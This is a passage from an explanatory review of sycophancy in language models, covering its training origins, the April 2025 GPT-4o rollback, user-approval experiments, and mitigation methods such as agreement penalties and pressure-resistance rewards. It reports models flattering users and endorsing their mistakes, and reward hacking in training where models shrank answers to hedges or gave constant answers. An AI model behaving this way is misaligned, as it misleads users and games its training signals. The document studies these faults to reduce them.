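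Blank's experiment offers more direct evidence. The researchers trained OLMo 3 by SFT on the chosen answers from its preference pairs, about half of them written by Qwen3-32B and most of the rest by a pool of other models. Sycophancy still rose, by less than half as much as with DPO, even though those answers contained little visible agreement to imitate. Imitating a teacher model's answers can apparently pass on some of its sycophancy. A result from Gupta and colleagues hints that this could happen even in pretraining. The one exception among their base models, Qwen2.5 7B, followed misleading cues about one and a half times as often as its tuned version. Its developers had used instruction-tuned models to write some of its pretraining text, which Gupta's team mention as a possible cause they could not test.

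Sycophancy could therefore be in place by the end of SFT and still originate in human preferences. Testing whether it does would require fine-tuning several copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts, with some copies learning from answers written by people and others from answers by teacher models whose sycophancy has already been measured. In the meantime, developers who rely on model-written answers can test the teacher for sycophancy before using its output for SFT or preference pairs. Reading the answers is a poor substitute for this test, since the pairs that more than doubled OLMo 3's sycophancy looked neutral.

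## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the reward for user approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In training this version, OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users approved of, which the checkpoint studies of open models did not include. But OpenAI changed several other things at the same time and has published no experiment that separates their effects, so the incident does not show whether people approve of sycophantic answers, or whether a model can become more sycophantic without a reward for approval. Researchers have since tested both questions.

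### The release and the rollback

OpenAI published a short account of the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and a longer one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The rollout to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

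According to OpenAI, besides flattering users, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Most of this is social sycophancy. Neither post gives a rate for any of these behaviours before or after the update, so the size of the change is not public.

### Several rewards in one score

After SFT, OpenAI trains its models by online RL with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave) and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI does not say what that signal was.

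Nor does it say how it combines the signals. The simplest way is a weighted sum, and a weighted sum is enough to show how the problem could arise. Take a prompt on which the user is wrong, and call the reward of the agreeing answer minus that of the correcting answer the reward gap. If signal *i* has weight *w_i* and produces a gap *G_i* on its own, the gap in the combined reward is

$$G = \sum_i w_i G_i,$$

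and in the ideal policy the odds of agreeing rather than correcting are exp(*G*/β) times what they were in the reference model. A signal that favours correction has a negative gap and holds agreement down. A new signal with a positive gap cancels part of that, even if nobody touches the old weights. Because GRPO standardises the scores in each group, a new signal that widens their spread also shrinks the contribution of every other signal.

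In an invented example, the established signals give a gap of −0.3, β is 0.1, and a developer has three new changes that each raise the gap by 0.12.

| Changes included | Reward gap | Odds of agreeing, as a multiple of the reference model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Any one | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Any two | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| All three | +0.06 | 1.8 |

With any one of the changes, the model still agrees much less than the reference model did, but with all three it agrees more. OpenAI often tests adjustments independently before combining them into a single model, and it reports that each change in the April update looked beneficial on its own. The effects of the real changes may not have added up so neatly, since some changes involved ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, which affect the model's input or knowledge rather than the reward. Even in the invented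 case, a single change more than triples the odds of agreeing, so a test for sycophancy would have detected it before the changes were combined. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process.

### Why the tests favoured the update

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The April model's results looked good. OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on harm done by malicious users. The company had some tests for hallucination and deception, but mostly used them to track progress rather than to block a release. Research on related matters, such as emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of the deployment process.

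OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model. But training had rewarded it for earning thumbs-up ratings, so better ratings were to be expected whether or not its answers had improved. Because the test measured much the same thing as the new reward, it could not reveal a fault in that reward.

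Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before launch, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI followed the users' response instead of the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a blogger who commented on OpenAI's longer post, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

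That is fair in hindsight, but a vague unease about style is hard to weigh against good numbers. The testers would have had a stronger case if they could have compared sycophancy scores for the old and new models. OpenAI has since committed to including such evaluations in its process, and to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

### Competing explanations

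Identifying which change was responsible would require an ablation, which repeats the training with one change left out. Two runs would be a start, one using the full update without the thumbs signal and the other using the old recipe with that signal added. If only a combination of changes caused the problem, testing three changes would require all eight combinations of including or omitting each one. The rollback can't identify the cause because it removed every change at once. OpenAI accordingly describes its diagnosis as an "early assessment" of changes that "may have played a part".

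OpenAI's posts leave at least three possible causes of the sycophancy. One is the thumbs signal, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the shift because users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. It is unclear how new this signal was. The first post describes thumbs data as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the second calls the signal an addition, and Willison was surprised that the company seemed not to have used the data this way before. Another possible cause is memory, which OpenAI had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The third is the model's personality, which the update adjusted to make ChatGPT feel more intuitive, according to the first post.

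So the incident is weaker evidence against approval rewards than people often assume. It does show that a training recipe containing such a reward produced a noticeably more sycophantic model, despite other rewards for correctness and for following the Model Spec, and that the standard checks did not prevent its release.

### Sycophancy as a negative reward in GPT-5

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic by making sycophancy part of the reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company had the model respond to conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, scored each response for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This practical method resembles the formal agreement penalties in the next section. OpenAI preferred it to relying on the system prompt, which is easy to edit but has less effect on what the model writes than training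 does.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Prevalence in real traffic, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (most recent version) | 0.145 | baseline |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | no figure given |

On offline prompts that could elicit a bad answer, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. The production figures, which come from a random sample of answers in early A/B tests, fell by a similar proportion. This is encouraging because a model that had only learned to recognise test prompts would not have improved as much in ordinary conversations. The baseline is also demanding, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o of summer 2025 rather than the version it had withdrawn in April.

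However, OpenAI explains neither the scoring scale nor the grading instructions. If similar instructions produced both the training reward and the test scores, some of the gain may reflect what this grader penalizes rather than what a person would call sycophancy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-main without web access answered 46% correctly and 47% wrongly, against 44% and 52% for GPT-4o. Sycophancy therefore fell without any visible loss of factual accuracy, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in far more than one reward, and its other improvements could hide a loss caused by the sycophancy reward. Estimating how much that reward reduces helpfulness would require comparing two versions that differ only in the reward, and OpenAI did not publish such a comparison.

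Later system cards add little that can be compared with these numbers. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The phrase suggests a model that dampens people's enthusiasm too much, which a sycophancy score alone would not penalise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on user-flagged hallucinations and on deceptive interactions with users, but no section in its chapters on health, hallucinations or alignment has sycophancy in the title. These cards also compare whole models, so even a precise figure would not identify which change in data, reward or objective produced it.

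### What people approve of

When users give a thumbs rating, they are often judging a response about their own beliefs or conduct. Most of the evidence on human preferences comes from people without that personal stake, such as the crowd workers in the 2023 experiments on misconceptions, who judged answers to other people's mistakes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that put 2,405 people in the United States in the user's place.

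In two of the experiments, participants read about one of four disputes and imagined themselves as the poster. The disputes came from the Reddit forum used in Cheng's earlier study of social sycophancy. In each, the community had found the poster in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the community. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The second also varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

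In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

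The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply, in points on a seven-point scale (for trust, a scale from 0 to 7).

| Outcome | Scenarios, style varied (804 people) | Scenarios, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
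| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the sycophantic replies higher, but reading them made people surer of themselves and less inclined to repair the relationship. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". Telling them that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

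The ratings are hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral condition. The alternative to validation was disapproval, and in the live chat the disapproving model was instructed to find the user's conduct morally unacceptable whatever they told it. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of harsh and possibly unfair criticism rather than a liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took "neutral" replies for implicit approval. The live conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so a participant who declined to apologise was not necessarily wrong, whereas the scenarios at least had a verdict from the community. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, which may not predict what people do after months of use.

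Cheng's team also measured how often 11 released models take the user's side. The average was 51% on posts where the community had blamed the poster and 47% on statements describing harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The 47% covers only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, typically about 1,400 of 6,560 per model, so the share of all answers that clearly endorsed the conduct was much lower.

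### Warmth without an approval reward

An experiment from the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that the GPT-4o update could have gone wrong even if it had changed only the model's personality. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used only SFT, with no reward. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite every answer with more empathy and validating language while keeping the content and factual accuracy the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

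The researchers tested each model before and after warmth training on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase across models and tasks, estimated by regression, was 7.4 points. Errors rose further when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question.

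| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy in the narrow sense accounts for the smaller part of this. About seven of the 11 extra points of error when the user was mistaken would have appeared even if the user had expressed no mistaken belief. The warm models had become less accurate in general and also more inclined to accept what the user believed.

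Ordinary side effects of fine-tuning probably don't explain the warm models' higher error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style, blunt and emotionally neutral. The resulting changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models' answers were shorter, but the effect of warmth was still 7 points after adjusting for length. The warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on a test of broad knowledge. All of them refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have found almost nothing wrong. Using a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm had a similar effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

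Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth in human writing tends to go with softening the truth and avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns to be warm also becomes more likely to do these things. They leave this as a hypothesis, and the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. In Cheng's first experiment, by contrast, the researchers kept the verdict the same and changed only the tone, and the warm version influenced participants' judgement no more than the neutral one. The danger seems to come less from friendly wording than from how training a model to be friendly changes its answers.

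This means that the personality adjustment may have caused the sycophancy in the GPT-4o incident, so the thumbs signal cannot be identified as the cause by elimination. Removing an approval reward would not fix sycophancy learned from warm example answers. For that, Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they tested neither approach.

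### If helpfulness means an immediate rating

Many developers would like to define a helpful answer as one that users rate highly, since ratings are cheap to collect and come from the people the product is for. In the live-chat experiment, participants rated the sycophantic model 0.46 points higher for quality. If a developer used that rating directly as the reward, the gap would multiply the odds of the sycophantic answer by 1.6 with β at 1, and by about 100 with β at 0.1. The exact numbers mean little, because the scale is arbitrary and the comparison was with a harsh alternative, but strong optimisation would magnify even a much smaller difference.

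User ratings can also mislead a developer who tests a less sycophantic model, just as win rates from a biased judge can. If users behave like Cheng's participants, they will rate the model lower in an A/B test and fewer will plan to return, so the team will conclude that it is less helpful. That may be partly true, since a model can correct people clumsily or refuse comfort to someone who needs it. The rest of the drop only reflects the loss of the flattery that the team set out to remove. An overall average cannot separate the two, but splitting the ratings by whether the user was right would help. If ratings fall only on prompts where the user was mistaken, the correction may have worked, whereas a fall on the other prompts suggests a worse model.

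After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Whether that works depends on how it measures satisfaction. In two of Cheng's experiments, including the live chat, people were 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic model, so a measure based on retention could have the same bias as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Asking people weeks later whether they had resolved the quarrel, or whether the advice had turned out well, would come closer to measuring long-term satisfaction, though the answers would arrive slowly and from fewer users.

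Discarding the ratings would also be a mistake. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a complaint about broken code or an ignored instruction gives the developer information it may not get elsewhere. The problem is mostly with ratings of answers that contradict the user, because a thumbs-down there may only reflect annoyance at being corrected. On those prompts, a developer could give the ratings less weight and use a correctness check to decide which answers to reward.

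## Subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward

OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy during training. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty for agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. Its size depends on how strongly the rest of the reward favours agreement and how hard training pushes towards high rewards. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a way to detect agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Researchers who have trained models against sycophancy differ mainly in how they do these two things.

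### When training increases agreement

Take a prompt on which the user is wrong, and let *A* be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. With *Z* again the total that makes the ideal policy's probabilities sum to one, Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the probability of agreement by

$$P^*(\text{agree}) - P_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

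Sycophancy rises exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward have a positive covariance across the reference model's answers, meaning that answers with more agreement tend to have a higher exponentiated reward.

The formula is easier to use in another form. Let *p* be the reference model's probability of agreeing, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the averages of exp(*r*/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. The change is then

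$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0.$$

Suppose a reference model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, every correcting answer gets 0.5, and β is 0.5. Then *m*₁ = e² ≈ 7.39, *m*₀ = e ≈ 2.72, and *Z* ≈ 4.12. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 4.67 / 4.12 ≈ 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the reference model nearly always corrects the user. With the same rewards, a model that agreed 1% of the time before training would agree only 2.7% of the time afterward. A developer can therefore limit the damage from a biased reward by starting from a model that already rarely agrees with users' mistakes.

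When β is large and optimisation is weak, exp(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β, so *m*₁ − *m*₀ has the same sign as the reward gap. Under strong optimisation, the average reward gap can mislead because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high rewards. Suppose, reversing the roles in a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, scores 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3, so the reward gap is −0.7 and the reward looks safe. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, agreement falls to 26% with β at 2 but rises to 71% with β at 0.5. Developers who check a reward model for sycophancy should therefore look at its highest-scoring agreeing answers as well as the average.

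### From labellers' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap in turn comes from how labellers judge mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, only affect the ranking within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap equals the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. This holds if the Bradley-Terry model fits the labellers' preferences and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity.

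However, the reward gap can be negative even when labellers choose agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth agrees so blatantly that it wins only 1% of the time. Labellers then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, because the tenth answer's large negative log-odds outweighs the small positive log-odds of the other nine. Audits of preference data count which kind of answer wins more often, so they can get the sign of the reward gap wrong.

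The proof also guarantees less when no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the preferences. The learned reward gap is then certain to have the same sign as the average log-odds only if the labellers' bias is large compared with the error in the model's fit. In one constructed case with four answers, the average log-odds is +0.32 but the learned reward gap is −0.07.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers favour agreement because some of them share the user's misconception. This would be most common where people label answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they give a thumbs-up. The researchers conjecture that such data produces more sycophantic rewards than data from independent labellers. The audit that found a stronger preference for validation in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but nobody has tested the conjecture by changing only who labels the answers.

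### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies *m*₁ by exp(−λ/β). Agreement stays at the reference model's rate when the result equals *m*₀, which gives

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If *m*₁ is already smaller than *m*₀, training reduces agreement without a penalty, so λ is zero. In the first example, the formula gives 0.5 × log(e²/e), or 0.5, and with that penalty the policy agrees 30% of the time again. In the example with a few very persuasive answers, the penalty at β = 0.5 is 0.86, even though the average reward gap favours correction.

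Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this correction produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that uncorrected training would have given. It lowers the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so relative probabilities stay the same among agreeing answers and among the rest. For example, if labellers preferred clear corrections to muddled ones, the policy still learns that preference in full.

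The guarantee is only that sycophancy won't rise. A reference model that agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time will still do so after training, and many models are already sycophantic by the end of SFT. Reducing the rate to 5% in the example would require a penalty of about 1.55.

The penalty also applies only to prompts where the user is wrong. The next table shows what happens in the example if a developer applies it to all prompts. The last column assumes that the reference model agrees with correct users 80% of the time and that the rewards are otherwise the same.

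| Penalty λ | Agreement when the user is wrong | Agreement when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 80% |
| 1 | 14% | 60% |
| 1.55 | 5% | 33% |

A penalty on all agreement that is strong enough to nearly eliminate sycophancy would also make the model dispute two out of three correct statements. The model would still score well on a test that includes only mistaken users.

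Calculating λ separately for each prompt takes too much compute at scale, because estimating *m*₁ and *m*₀ requires sampling and scoring many answers, and the values may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a mistaken user, which keeps the average rate of agreement from rising but overcorrects some prompts and undercorrects others.

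### How often real reward models favour agreement

To test whether the problem arises in practice, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of the stated-belief and pushback questions from Sharma's tests. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to support the user in half of the answers and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for pushback than for tentative suggestions.

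These rewards favoured correction on most prompts. The exact share is uncertain because the two system prompts may have changed more than whether the response agreed with the user. The instruction to support the user also forbade any admission that the user might be wrong, so some of the gap may reflect higher rewards for confident, encouraging prose. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct. In one example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

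They then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a positive gap and decreased on the others. The theory nearly guarantees this pattern when the same reward model sorts the prompts and selects the answers. The test also shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers predicts how selection changes sycophancy in another model's ordinary answers. A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

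None of these tests includes the penalty. Shapira and colleagues say that their correction remains theoretical, and they leave to later work whether a minimal penalty preserves more helpfulness than a cruder one.

### Detecting agreement with a probe

Earlier penalties were cruder. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, fitted so that the sum is high for one kind of text and low for another. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman used a probe to get a sycophancy score from a reward model's activations, then subtracted that score from the reward. Best-of-N selection with the altered reward gave less sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues cite this result as support for a single shared penalty. Others have since used probes as rewards to reduce hallucination.

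Best-of-N is a less demanding test of a detector than reinforcement learning. Because best-of-N doesn't change the model, an answer the detector wrongly passes can be selected only if the model happens to produce it among the N draws. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that agree with the user in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues expect this to be the main practical difficulty, since a model can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating agreement, and a detector may not be able to distinguish such soft endorsement from neutrality.

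### Comparing each answer with one given without pressure

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) ran the reinforcement learning and avoided the need for labels showing which users are wrong. Each prompt includes a short piece of evidence, and they judged the model's answer against the one it gave when it saw the same evidence without a user's opinion.

For each of 800 questions in mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion, a language model wrote a claim, its opposite and evidence for each. In the training prompts, the user asserts the first claim with one of three levels of authority, from a student who has a feeling about it to a Nobel laureate who is certain. The evidence supports the user in half the prompts and contradicts them in the other half, so a model can't score well by always agreeing or always disagreeing.

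The reward relies on a small classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It has five parts:

- **Pressure resistance** is high when the answer does not contradict the one the model gave without pressure.
- **Context fidelity** is high when the answer given without pressure entails the new one.
- **Position consistency** is entailment minus contradiction, and counts only when the evidence goes against the user.
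- **An agreement penalty** subtracts points for hedging phrases and for matching the user's claim.
- **Factual correctness** applies only to mathematics and physics.

The last part of the reward uses the same formula as context fidelity, so in effect it gives context fidelity more weight on factual questions and doesn't independently check the facts. If the model was wrong without pressure, the reward teaches it to stay wrong under pressure.

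Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on answers it had given without pressure, then trained it with GRPO. Their first attempt failed because of reward hacking. By step 400 the average answer had shrunk to fewer than 60 tokens, because very short hedging answers all earned about the same reward, which left GRPO little to learn from. The researchers stabilised training by giving zero reward to answers under 60 words and setting β to 0.2.

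They then tested five models on 200 questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, a kind of pressure absent from the training data.

| Model | Sycophantic answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% | 61.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8% | 58.9% |

It is encouraging that the drop of about 16 points transfers to a new situation, but every model still went along with the user more than half the time. On a simple "Are you sure?" challenge, sycophancy rates were at most 6.2% before training and 1.9% after, so there was little room to improve. On Cheng's measures of social sycophancy, Mohsin and colleagues report improvements of 11 to 18 points in validation and indirectness, but no improvement in accepting the user's framing or taking the user's side in moral disputes.

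These figures call for some caution because all five drops lie within one point of each other, a narrower spread than chance would usually produce with 200 questions. The text also doesn't match the tables in places. For example, according to the text, answers shifted less under pressure in every model, but in the table Llama 3.1's answers shifted slightly more on factual questions.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 with each part of the reward removed in turn. Removing the pressure-resistance part made the measured shift in the model's answers under pressure about five times as large and barely changed the other measures. This shows that the parts can act separately. It is weaker evidence that each part captures a real fault, because the measures use the same classifier and nearly the same formulas as the rewards.

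To validate their agreement detector, Mohsin and colleagues replaced the model's answers with text that always asserted the user's opinion, and the agreement score was only 0.008. This is probably because the formula measures whether the user's opinion entails the answer, and an opinion does not entail an answer that agrees with it and then adds a reason. The penalty seems to have acted mostly on hedging. The formula also does not account for whether the evidence supports the user, so a more sensitive version would penalize warranted agreement, and the other parts of the reward would have to offset that penalty.

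Mohsin and colleagues did not test the trained models on general skills or compare their ordinary answers with the original models', so it is unknown whether the training made the models less helpful.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Another method that needs no labels comes from survey design. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent answers and predicts how others will answer, and an answer scores higher when it is more common than the respondents predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this rule as a GRPO reward, with 64 answers sampled from one model as the respondents.

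Each prompt contains a true/false question and the user's opinion. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people will say "true". If a share *x̄* of the responses gives an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions for it is *ȳ*, that answer scores log(*x̄*/*ȳ*). A second term rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 48 of the 64 responses correctly say "false" and 16 agree with the user and say "true", while the geometric means of the predictions are 60% for "false" and 40% for "true". The correct answer scores log(0.75/0.60), or +0.22, and the sycophantic one scores log(0.25/0.40), or −0.47.

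The same arithmetic would reward sycophancy if the proportions were reversed. Accurate predictions should prevent this. An honest answer reflects what the model believes, so it provides information about the other responses. A response that merely repeats the user's opinion provides no such information, and once the predictions account for these responses, they are no more common than predicted. On this basis, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one. The proof treats each response as a rational agent with its own private evidence, and it compares rewards without showing that training will reduce sycophancy. Training can even favour the user's view while the predictions are still poor, and sycophancy rose temporarily in four of the five runs on these questions that used some version of this reward.

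The results were good on SmolLM3 3B. Mytsyk and colleagues trained it on 800 questions and tested it on 100, asking each with and without the user's opinion. The share of answers that changed when the opinion was added fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion, their only check on helpfulness, fell by two points, which could be due to chance on a test of 100 questions.

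Other models benefited less.

| Model | Change in the share of answers that flip (points) | Change in turns before giving way, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −19.0 | +0.79 |
| Phi-3 mini | −9.2 | +1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.0 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 | +0.62 |

The last column shows results from separate training on five-turn conversations in which the user keeps pressing the model. All five models held out longer in these conversations, although the gains for Llama and Qwen were not statistically significant. On single questions, three of the five did not improve. Qwen3 started at 10%, so it had less room to improve than SmolLM3.

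A model can also score zero on this test by giving the same answer to every question, since its answers then never change. This happened to SmolLM3 when the researchers removed the reward for accurate predictions. Under the training prompt, its sycophancy fell by 24 points, but its accuracy when the prompt included the user's opinion fell by 25. Phi-3 collapsed in the same way late in training, and the researchers used accuracy to choose an earlier checkpoint. Detecting the collapse in that run required correct answers, which the method is meant to work without.

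It is also unclear why the method works. Rewarding accurate predictions alone lowered SmolLM3's flips by 13.6 points, even though that reward does not depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have helped, since it states that an answer more common than expected will receive a higher reward. Of three related scoring rules, one that also rewards rarer answers more did about as well. The other two, which reward only agreement with other responses, did not reduce sycophancy significantly. The researchers ran each experiment once.

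When the answers are known, it is simpler to reward correctness. In the same study, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one reduced SmolLM3's flips to 5% and raised its accuracy under pressure by 17 points. A developer who knows that the user is wrong about a true/false question also knows the right answer and can reward it directly. A correctness reward also doesn't penalize warranted agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did at least as well with about one eightieth of the computation. Label-free rewards are therefore worth the extra computation mainly where labels are scarce, but these experiments cover only questions with known answers, so it remains unclear how well label-free rewards work on other questions.

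### Letting other people in a dispute veto the answer

Personal advice often has no correct answer to reward, and a penalty on all agreement would lower the reward for supporting someone who had behaved well. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model simulate the other people affected by the advice and uses their simulated judgments to decide when agreement is acceptable. The method changes the preference pairs, not the reward formula, but it serves the same purpose as a penalty that applies only when agreement would wrong somebody.

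A frozen copy of the model reads a user's account of a conflict, lists the people with a stake in it and keeps the three most relevant. For example, for a researcher who wants to have AI write their conference reviews, it picks the papers' authors, the area chair and the researcher's partner. The model in training then produces ten varied replies, some written from these people's points of view. The frozen copy classifies each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back, and simulates whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto that stance. A reply that everyone accepts becomes the chosen answer in a pair, and a reply that somebody vetoes becomes the rejected one. Training uses a variant of DPO with an extra term that raises the probability of the chosen answers.

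Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied this to four models from different developers, each with 8 to about 14 billion parameters. The table gives their main results, averaged over the four models for the first two tests.

| Test | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice: difference from the human rate of endorsement | 0 | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Statements of harmful intent: user endorsed | 0% | 34.4% | 3.4% |
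| Forum posts where the community blamed the poster: poster cleared | 0% | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each side in turn: both narrators cleared | 0% | 62.9% | 26.6% |

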